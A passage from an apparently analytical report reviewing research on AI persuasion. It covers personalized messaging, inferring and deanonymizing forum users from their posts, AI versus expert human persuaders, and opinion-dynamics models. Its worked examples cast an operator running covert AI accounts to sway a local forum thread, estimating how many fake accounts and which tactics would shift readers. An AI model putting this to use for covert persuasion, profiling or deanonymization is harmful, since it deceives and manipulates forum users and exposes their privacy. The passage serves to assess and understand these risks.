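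*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports positive results from several studies of tailoring messages to personality, including one in which ChatGPT wrote individual ads for a trip to Rome and for Nike sneakers. The researchers knew the 297 participants' personalities from a questionnaire, whereas an operator in a forum would have to infer them. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, combined 41 studies of inferring personality from online traces, tailoring messages to it, or both. After they accounted for flaws in the studies, the effect of the whole process was close to zero.

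Other meta-analyses are less relevant to forum arguments. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) reviewed 53 experiments and found personalized ads slightly more effective, according to the headline of an article by the trade journalist Natasha Randhawa, *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*. But a shoe ad can benefit from reaching someone who wants shoes, which is different from making a better case for a policy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) cannot settle the dispute because only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly used personalization.

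### Why the results disagree

The amount of personal data probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Salvi and colleagues supplied six traits and found a possible gain, while Hackenburg and Margetts supplied up to nine and found none. The traits were also much the same, with both sets including age, gender, education and party.

How the model used the data may matter more. Argyle and colleagues compared summaries of the arguments in their generic and tailored messages and found that GPT-4 had changed the presentation but made largely the same case. Salvi and colleagues found almost no difference in writing style between GPT-4's debates with and without personal data, and suspect that the model raised different issues. If so, tailoring could help when it leads the model to a better argument, but do little when it only changes the wording.

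Tailoring has less to add when the generic message is already strong. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best case for a policy may appeal to most people. A model may also misjudge what a group believes or reduce its members to a stereotype, so a message written for "a Democrat" could suit few actual Democrats.

Hackenburg and Margetts also thought personalization might work better in conversation, but the *Science* study tested it in conversations and still found a gain of only 0.4 points. One reason may be that a model in a conversation already tailors its replies to what the person says. In the debates, GPT-4 rebutted its opponent's arguments whether or not it had personal data, so the comparison measured the added effect of that data rather than the effect of tailoring as a whole.

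The value of answering someone's own reasons is also uncertain. In the *Science* study, conversations were roughly 50% more persuasive than single messages, but Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for their six-turn conversations. The conversations also differed from the single messages in length and amount of evidence, so these comparisons don't isolate the benefit of answering someone's reasons.

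Sample size probably explains most of the dispute. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. If the true gain from tailoring to traits were 0.4 points and people's changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure), an experiment would need about 22,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Small studies of an effect this size will give scattered results, and those that reach statistical significance will usually overestimate it. The large experiments suggest an average gain of less than a point or two, though some issues or readers may respond more.

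### Guessing traits from public posts

Participants in most of these experiments reported their own traits, but a system in a forum has to infer users' traits, and its accuracy depends greatly on the trait.

Models are good at finding facts that people reveal indirectly. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit user who complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, which GPT-4 recognized as a traffic maneuver associated with Melbourne. Across 520 Reddit profiles, the best model's first guess about attributes such as location, age, occupation and income was right about 85% of the time. But the study could score only attributes that human readers had worked out from the posts and related clues, so the error rate for all users would be higher. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports a manual check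 of 1,000 attributes that GPT-4 had inferred about Reddit users, with accuracy between 85% and 100% across five groups.

Political affiliation is harder to infer when people aren't discussing politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to classify Reddit users as Republican or Democratic from their posts on other subjects. It scored an F1 of 0.61 on a user's comments in a single community and 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident guesses across communities. Guessing at random would give about 0.5. Posts about religion or health revealed more than posts about sports or music. On Debate.org, the combined score was only 0.69. The Reddit users were popular members of partisan communities, so people with weaker loyalties would probably be harder to classify.

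Personality is even harder to infer. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) gave two models two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians and compared the models' ratings with a short personality questionnaire. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. Squared, these mean that the ratings accounted for only about 3% to 10% of the differences between people, in line with the 5% that Perla and colleagues found across studies. A longer questionnaire might have produced somewhat better agreement. The models also rated people as less agreeable and conscientious than they rated themselves. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave nearly the same ratings each time it read the same posts, so consistent ratings don't show that a profile is correct.

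Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but each guess added to a profile increases the chance that it contains an error, as each label does in a chain of stance labels. If three guesses are independent and each has an 85% chance of being correct, all three will be correct only about 61% of the time.

### When the guess is wrong

A wrong guess about the reader can make an argument less persuasive than a generic one. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, messages tailored to the wrong traits had about half the effect of generic messages. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, readers rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's wrongly tailored appeals at 4.55 out of 7, compared with 4.94 for its generic appeals. Human writers' mismatched appeals were not clearly less persuasive than their generic ones, perhaps because the writers had tailored them less heavily. Most real mistakes would be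 smaller than the mismatches in this test, where the researchers gave an older, religious, right-leaning man an appeal meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

This is probably because the argument rests on something the reader doesn't care about. If the Mill Street commenter is a socialist, a complaint about taxes won't persuade them and may make them see its author as an opponent.

Suppose a correct guess about the reader adds 0.4 points to the effect of a generic message, as in the *Science* study, and a wrong guess removes 3.1, the loss in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment. Tailoring then helps on average only if the system guesses right at least 89% of the time, because 0.89 × 0.4 is about equal to 0.11 × 3.1. The two numbers come from different kinds of experiment, so the threshold is only illustrative, but many of the error rates above are too high to meet it. Answering the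 reasons in the comment avoids this risk, although the system can still misread them.

### The privacy objection

Profiling can harm people even if it persuades nobody. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) pointed out that a model can violate someone's privacy by correctly inferring a private trait from patterns in other people's data, even if they never disclosed it. A user who posts about health and science has not agreed to a stranger recording a guess about their politics. Wrong guesses cause a different problem, because the user cannot correct a profile they don't know exists.

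An attentive reader might draw the same conclusions from these public posts, but few would go through years of a stranger's comments, and pseudonymous users have relied on that. Staab and colleagues estimate that models drew these conclusions at about a hundredth of the cost of human labelers and 240 times as fast. They also found that models could still infer many attributes after software had removed personal information from the text.

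A detailed profile can also expose a person's name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News and gave a description of each person to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 67% of them, and nine in ten of the names it gave were right. These users had originally linked their accounts to their professional profiles, so people who try to stay anonymous would be harder to identify. Still, each attempt cost a few dollars. Someone who has argued about a local street under a pseudonym may have good reasons to keep their name private.

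## AI compared with human persuaders

An organization that wants to sway a thread could pay people to write its replies instead of using AI. Researchers who compared AI with human persuaders reached different conclusions in 2025 and 2026, partly because the models improved and partly because newer experiments used conversations instead of single messages.

### Rough parity in the early studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It measured the gap between the AI's effect and the human effect using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. The average gap was 0.02 in the AI's favor, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so neither side had a clear advantage.

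But the results of the 12 comparisons varied widely, and chance explained only about a quarter of the variation. Seven comparisons used a single written message, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the search for studies ended in May 2025. Two measured how persuasive readers found a message, not whether it changed their views.

The researchers found that model, format and topic together accounted for 82% of the variation, but they had to estimate six numbers from 12 results. Their analysis also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4 when format and topic were held equal, which is hard to believe. They warned that the analysis may have fitted the quirks of a few studies. The finding of parity is therefore weak evidence of how a current model would do in a conversation.

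One of the seven studies had already found an AI advantage. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

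| Persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed the human | Change in accuracy with Claude | Change in accuracy with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | +12.2 points | +7.8 points |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | −15.1 points | −7.8 points |

The last two columns compare accuracy with that of people who took the quiz alone. Claude improved people's accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it argued for correct answers, and reduced it more when it argued for incorrect ones.

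Despite the payments, the human persuaders averaged only 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 beat the human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first experiment.

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point with each further question. The decline came almost entirely from the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of the correct answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Similar experiences with a human persuader made no difference. People apparently learned to discount Claude's arguments after noticing it was wrong. Readers who keep meeting the same account in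 a forum might also learn to discount it, but a false statement about rent control is harder to notice than a wrong answer to a trivia question.

### Conversations and political advertisements

Advertising offers another benchmark because political campaigns mostly use it to persuade people. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested AI conversations before the 2024 American presidential election. As Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

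The model was more persuasive with people who opposed its candidate. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump. Similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about ten points.

The best comparison for these figures comes from *The small effects of political advertising are small*, in which Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The conversations in the American experiment therefore had roughly 1.6 to 2.5 times the effect of an advertisement. In *AI chatbots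 are reshaping political persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) put the ratio at about four, but they used only the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters.

Vargiu and Nai contrast the 2 to 3 point change in an average rating with an estimate that advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the advertising estimate is a change in the share of votes. Coppock and colleagues also measured intended votes and found an effect of 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

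Conversations also did better than advertisements on policy. In a smaller experiment on legalizing psychedelic drugs, they moved opinion by about 10 to 14 points. A professionally made video about a policy issue usually moves opinion by about 4.5 points, according to Smithsonian magazine.

These ratios compare people who have already received the message. An advertisement can reach people who didn't choose to see it, while a conversation needs someone willing to type replies for about six minutes. The political scientist Ethan Porter, who was not involved in the research, expected it would be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots at all.

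### The experiments with experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues report four experiments that tested what skilled humans can do in a conversation, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. The advertisements and the quiz experiment don't show this, because advertisements aren't conversations and the human persuaders in the quiz experiment were ordinary participants.

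In the first three, persuadees rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals and were then randomly matched with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The conversations lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, to persuade people with information.

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points compared with the control group. The human persuaders did worse in every group:

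| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 conversations during the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The issues, a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

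The researchers sought strong human opponents for the AI. To pick the tournament winners, they had 1,154 people compete over four rounds and invited about the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted for the proposals they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically each held about 10,000 conversations.

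The human persuaders were also well paid. Canvassers received £140 an hour. Debaters received £30 an hour plus a bonus for each conversation, averaging about £8.50, based on how close their effect came to the AI's. The four best persuaders in each of the three skilled groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Lack of effort is therefore a much less likely explanation here than in the quiz experiment.

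The researchers found nobody who was clearly more persuasive than the AI in the first two experiments. They estimated each person's effect separately, since a few people could be better than the AI even if the average person is not. The best individual estimate was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average in those experiments. Because each person had only a handful of conversations, the method pulls extreme estimates towards the group average, so it could understate the effect of an exceptionally persuasive person. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

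The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group. The AI's lead was larger among people who initially disagreed more, perhaps partly because those who already agreed could not shift as far.

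In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, so the humans had not simply chosen the wrong style.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The second experiment changed both sides to try to close the gap. On the human side, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view and what the AI would have written at any point.

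The debaters' messages became 19% longer and contained 54% more fact-checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

For the AI side, the researchers slowed some models down and shortened their messages:

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 |
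| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 |
| Limited AI | 55 | 92 |
| Ordinary AI | 294 | Under 1 |

Matching the length was awkward, because models follow instructions about word counts only loosely. The researchers therefore adjusted the requested length every day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is a model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already completed, the next target is:

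target = (*E* − *pM*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and a model has averaged 57 over the first half of its conversations. The new target is (51 − 0.5 × 57) ÷ 0.5 = 45 words, which would bring the final average down to 51.

With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limited AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary AI. Its conversations had almost as many turns, so longer conversations do not explain the ordinary AI's advantage.

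The researchers assigned persuadees at random, so the limits must have caused the loss of persuasiveness. The AI's advantage over these debaters therefore depended on writing much more in much less time. If it had come from better judgment about what to say in a short message, some of it should have remained under the limits.

The test doesn't show which effect of the limits mattered. The researchers changed speed and length together, so a 300-word reply that arrives after a minute and a half might work as well as an instant one. People also enjoyed talking with the limited AI less and felt less understood by it. Their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell most, by about 12 points each. The AI's claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this drop explains the loss in persuasiveness, which fits the link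 between claims and persuasion in their earlier work.

That explanation is incomplete. The debaters' increase of 54%, or about 1.6 claims, took them from roughly three claims per conversation to between four and five. The limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Either its claims were less persuasive on average, or the debaters made up the difference in some other way. The researchers' own analysis is consistent with this. With the limited AI included, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though this could be due to chance.

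More claims might help because each one adds a little, because one of them is more likely to suit the reader, or because a long list of reasons looks like a strong case. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, but they do count against a rival explanation, that the AI persuades by using words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". Liu and colleagues linked Claude's advantage to such words in the quiz experiment, but in the experiments with experts, the AI used fewer of them than the human persuaders did.

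### Raising money for charity

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the persuasion strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behavior most. Instructing an AI to give information about the issue increased support for a petition much more than other instructions did, but it had about the same effect as the others on whether people signed.

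Hackenburg and colleagues therefore used a different instruction in their fourth experiment, which measured donations. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what individual gifts to the charity Save the Children would achieve. The model competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. After the conversation, each person they had tried to persuade could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

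Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1), or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. Claude persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave.

The researchers describe this as more than three times the canvassers' effect. The ratio is less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about ordinary donations. The objection is fair, because giving away 20 pence of an unexpected bonus is easier than setting up a monthly payment. The canvassers had probably also learned their trade face to face, where refusing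 is more awkward than in a text chat.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the persuadees again. In the three opinion experiments, 2,782 people answered the same questions, five to ten months after their conversations:

| | Effect right after | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
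| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 to 2.4 |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the earlier British experiments, more than a third of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month, so opinions probably continue to drift back after the first month.

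The small effect that remained months later suggests that people had not merely told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since they would have had little reason to repeat it. The AI also kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did, so there is no sign that its fast, dense messages produced an especially shallow change of mind. But the researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance. The lasting effect may also be as small as 0.4 points, which is of little use to an operator who gets only one conversation with each person. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would maintain the change or add to it.

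The donation effect did not last. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people from the fourth experiment another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on what they gave.

### What carries over to a forum

In the experiments, as in a forum, strangers argued in writing about public issues. The people being persuaded didn't know whether they were dealing with software, just as readers of a covert account don't. The AI's success with people who initially disagreed is also relevant, since those are the people a counterargument addresses.

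Speed matters less in a forum than in a live chat. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word message would take almost nine minutes to write. That is far too slow for a live chat, but a committed forum user can easily spend that long on a reply, and readers can't tell how long it took. Forums also let people paste in text and type while they wait for an answer, which the experiments prevented. A skilled person might therefore come closer to the AI in a thread than in these conversations, though no one has tested this directly. The AI would still save the operator a great deal of labor, because it can write the same reply in seconds and move on to the next thread.

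A bigger difference is attention, since the persuadees had agreed to take part, received about £12 an hour, and each had only one partner to answer for a quarter of an hour. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that this makes persuasion unusually easy, because participants volunteer their attention and trust the AI by default. Tadepalli also suspects that people who sign up for such studies don't hold their views very strongly. The fact that 48% of opponents changed sides doesn't show whether this is true, since someone can oppose a policy without caring much about it.

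In a forum, the number of readers can easily matter more than the quality of the argument. If an AI's reply moves each of its 10 readers by 13 points and a human debater's reply moves each of its 20 readers by 8, the debater produces more total change (160 points against 130). Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about online content in general, where audience size varies far more than the persuasiveness of the message.

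People in the experiments also heard only from their persuader. In a thread, other users can answer the AI and point out its mistakes, which people in the experiments were bad at spotting on their own. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people thought their partner had made things up (0.05). A bystander may also influence people without offering a rebuttal. Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, added a second AI to conversations between a person and an AI persuader. People changed their attitudes more when the second AI accepted the argument and less when it resisted.

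Finally, all the human persuaders were strangers to their audience. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. Long-standing members of a forum know one another's expertise and past arguments, and may trust a regular over a new account that makes a better argument.

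## How replies to individuals add up to a change in group opinion

Suppose nine people are discussing whether to close Mill Street, and a reply moves one of them by 8 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The group's average opinion moves by only 0.9 points. It will move further if the change spreads, which can happen when people pass on arguments, adjust towards the views of those they listen to, or go along with what looks like the majority.

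### Passing on arguments

According to persuasive arguments theory, which the psychologists Burnstein and Vinokur developed in the 1970s, people base an opinion on the arguments they know for and against it. Each person knows only some of the arguments and learns others through discussion. In a group that already leans one way, most of the arguments people bring up favor that side. Members therefore hear new reasons for what they already thought, and the average opinion becomes more extreme. Psychologists call this group polarization.

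A rival explanation is social comparison, in which people see where others stand and shift to keep up with the side their group favors. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur maintained that arguments are enough to explain the shift. They were responding to Sanders and Baron, who thought arguments and comparison were both at work.

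The theories make opposite predictions about a group split into two camps of similar size. If comparison drives the shift, each camp should become more extreme, but if arguments drive it, the camps should move closer because each hears reasons it lacked. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments on such groups, with 455 students, in which the camps moved much closer together. They converged less on more popular topics, presumably because the students had already heard more of the arguments. If so, a counterargument should change opinions more in a new dispute about a local street than in an old one about abortion.

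Mäs and Flache (2013) turned the theory into a model in *Differentiation without Distancing*. Each person's opinion is the average of the few arguments they rely on, each counted as +1 or −1. In a conversation, one person adopts an argument from the other and forgets the one they heard longest ago. Suppose a reader relies on two arguments for keeping Mill Street open and four for closing it. Their opinion is (2 − 4) ÷ 6 = −0.33, or 33 on a scale from 0 (close it) to 100 (keep it open). If a reply gives them a new argument for keeping it open and they forget one for closing it, they move to 50. If they instead forget one for keeping it open, they stay at 33. Either way, they may repeat the new argument to someone who never saw the original reply.

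In the model's simulations with 20 people, every group reached consensus when people had little preference for talking to those with similar opinions. When the preference was strong, many groups split into two opposed camps, although nobody was trying to differ from anyone else.

Mäs and Flache then tested the idea on 96 people in groups of eight, who discussed where to build a leisure center between two invented towns. Each participant received three arguments, two for one town and one for the other. They met like-minded partners for three rounds and opponents for the next four. When participants exchanged arguments, the two sides moved apart during the like-minded rounds and back together during the rounds with opponents. When they exchanged only their positions, the like-minded rounds had no clear effect, and the sides came together about a third as fast in the later rounds. Mäs and Flache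 had arranged the arguments so that like-minded partners could give each other new reasons only for the side they shared, which made the early split more likely. Participants also had no prior attachment to the towns.

An average also leaves out the number of arguments a person knows. In the model, someone who knows no arguments against a proposal is at +1 whether they know three arguments for it or six. Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, found that both the number of arguments and their persuasiveness influenced groups. A weighted average could not explain the effect of number.

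Answering people can also backfire. In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) found evidence in two studies that people become more extreme partly because they repeat their own view. A reply that provokes a poster into defending the closure five more times could therefore strengthen their support for it.

### Moving towards the people one listens to

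Another family of models includes opinions but not arguments. In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced in 1974, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. The weights are fixed and represent how much each person listens to each of the others.

*The DeGroot Learning Model* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives an example with three people whose opinions, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, start at 100, 0 and 0. In each round, the first person averages all three opinions equally, the second averages their own opinion with the first's, and the third gives a quarter of the weight to the second's opinion and three-quarters to their own. After one round they are at 33, 50 and 0, and after two at 28, 42 and 13. Eventually all three converge on 27.

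The average started at 33, so the group has shifted by 6 points without anyone offering a new argument. It shifted because the first person has less influence on the outcome (3/11) than each of the others (4/11). Friedkin argues in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization* that unequal influence produces such shifts in groups generally. Listening less to others gives a person more influence, and someone who never listens pulls the whole group to their own position, as long as everyone else listens to them at least indirectly.

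Software with a fixed goal never listens in this sense, so DeGroot's model predicts that it would always win. Real people rarely give up their views so completely. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, proposed a more general model in which people's original reasons continue to affect them. In its common form, the rule is:

new opinion = *s* × (weighted average of everyone's current opinion) + (1 − *s*) × own starting opinion

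The susceptibility *s* runs from 0, for people who never move, to 1, which gives DeGroot's model.

Suppose nine people start at 40 on keeping Mill Street open, and one software agent argues for keeping it open and stays at 100. Everyone weighs all ten opinions equally, including their own, and *s* is 0.5. In the first round, the average is (9 × 40 + 100) ÷ 10 = 46, so each person moves to 0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × 40 = 43. In the second, they move to 44.4. They stop when the rule returns the opinion they already hold:

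*x* = 0.5 × (9*x* + 100) ÷ 10 + 0.5 × 40

This simplifies to 0.55*x* = 25, so the people settle at about 45.5. If three such agents join the nine people, they settle at 52. The result depends heavily on *s*:

| Susceptibility (*s*) | One agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| 0.5 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| 0.9 | 68.4 | 81.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

A single agent can therefore have almost no effect or move everyone to its position, depending on how attached people are to their starting views. If *s* is 0.5, even a thousand agents could not push the nine people past 70, because the starting view of 40 always makes up half of each person's opinion. If *s* is 1, one agent can eventually bring everyone to 100, but they would only be at 79 after ten rounds, and many threads end sooner.

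Nobody can observe a person's susceptibility, *s*, directly from a thread, and it probably differs between people and topics. *Friedkin–Johnsen Social Influence Dynamics on Networks* (2026) derives formulas for how much the final opinions depend on each person's *s*, but an operator would still need to measure *s*. When Friedkin and Johnsen published their model, they knew of no research program that had tested its predictions.

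Averaging opinions can also make a group more accurate, because independent errors cancel out. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* proves that a large society of people who learn by averaging reaches the truth only if the influence of its most influential member approaches zero as the society grows. An operator who adds accounts in proportion to a forum's growth would break this condition, because the accounts' combined influence would not shrink, even if each had little influence.

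### Following the apparent majority

People may also go along with a majority without hearing any reasons. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, asked 123 students to say which of three lines matched another in length. Each student sat in a group whose other members were working with the experimenter and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. People judging such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but these students gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

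Asch then varied the number of opponents:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 37.1% | 31.2% |

The pressure stopped growing after three or four people, so many agreeing accounts might influence a reader little more than a few would. Unanimity mattered more than the size of the majority. One partner who answered correctly cut the errors to about a quarter of their former level, and even a dissenter who gave a worse answer than the majority brought errors down to 9%. If the same holds in a forum, one persistent opponent could undo much of the effect of a false majority.

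In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Switzerland with 210 people and still found the effect. The error rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when they paid participants for correct answers. They also asked political questions, such as whether the federal government should have more power, and found a conformity rate of 38%.

People can go along with a group without believing it. Some of Asch's students decided that the majority must be right, but others gave the wrong answer so as not to spoil the experiment. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, therefore measured private opinion before and after a discussion. They asked students at Penn State whether the university should have fired its football coach, Joe Paterno, after a child abuse scandal. Some students then spent 30 to 45 minutes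 in a group that unanimously opposed their view, while a control group only read information against it. According to Franzen and Mader, 38% of the first group (about 13 of 34 people) changed their opinion, compared with 8% of the second (about two of 24). Mallinson and Hatemi attribute most of the changes to hearing the information from other people, and put those due to social pressure alone at about 10%.

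Conformity also depends on who the majority seems to be. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a Bosnian study in which students conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. Accounts that pose as local residents might benefit from this effect in a way that openly labeled bots would not.

The best-known estimate of how many people it takes to change a group comes from Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They placed 194 people in ten online groups, where randomly paired players tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. Players earned money when their names matched and lost money when they didn't. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added a committed minority that always used a different one. When the minority made up less than 25% of the group, an average of 6%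 of the other players had adopted its name by the end. When it made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% had. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the one that failed.

A simple calculation shows why the threshold can be so sharp. Suppose a player remembers the last 12 encounters and uses whichever name came up more often. If a quarter of partners use the new name, the player has about a 1.4% chance of hearing it in at least seven of the 12 encounters. If only a fifth use it, the chance is 0.4%. Each player who switches makes the next switch more likely, so a small difference at the start can decide whether the new name spreads before those players switch back.

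Operators can't simply apply the 25% figure to political opinions. The players didn't care which name won and lost money by holding out, while someone who wants Mill Street closed cares about the outcome and loses little by disagreeing. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value and that people committed to an existing behavior are harder to shift. Their result probably applies better to a forum's habits, such as how rude a reply may be, because people have a reason to match those.

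*Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in Opinion Dynamics* presents a theoretical model in which an initial minority often wins even without manipulation. In models of this kind, people meet in small groups, adopt the group's majority view, and break ties according to a shared prejudice. With groups of four and a prejudice that favors the minority, support of 30% grows to 35% after one round, 43% after two and 58% after three. But most people don't abandon their view each time three others outvote them, so these numbers are a poor guide to how opinion would change in an actual forum.

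### Readers who never post

Silent readers usually outnumber the people who write. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, the writers influence these readers, who influence nobody. A silent reader who starts at 40, has an *s* of 0.5 and weighs the ten accounts in the Mill Street thread equally also settles at 45.5. If 90 such people read the thread, their combined but unseen change is ten times that of the nine writers.

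People can change their minds without joining an exchange. Readers of single messages in the 2025 *Science* study and De Wynter and Yuan's listeners did, although both groups had agreed to pay attention. Silent readers might be easier to persuade than people who post, because they have no public position to defend and, unlike the people in Brauer and colleagues' discussions, don't entrench their views by restating them. But they may also not care enough to think about the arguments. The group experiments by Asch, Mäs and Flache, and Centola and colleagues required everyone to take part, so they can't show whether silent readers are easier to persuade.

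A thread also affects what readers think other people believe. In the rent-cap thread, six people support the cap, and four people and five covert accounts oppose it. If a reader starts out thinking opinion is evenly split, and gives that impression as much weight as meeting 20 people, they would estimate support at (10 + 6) ÷ 30 = 53% after reading the ten real comments. After all 15, the estimate would be (10 + 6) ÷ 35 = 46%, so the covert accounts would lead the reader to think most people oppose the cap. If the reader knew that one operator ran all five accounts and counted them as one person, the estimate would be 52%.

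That calculation assumes readers treat comments as a rough poll. Many readers know that commenters are not typical, and would adjust their estimate less. Readers who do believe they are in the minority may keep quiet, which would make the thread more one-sided without changing anyone's opinion of the cap.

### Where real groups depart from the models

The Mill Street example assumes that people listen to everyone equally, trust the agent as much as a neighbor, and face no rival agent. Changing these assumptions, with *s* still at 0.5, removes most or all of the 5.5-point gain:

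| Change to the example with one agent | Where the nine people settle |
|---|---|
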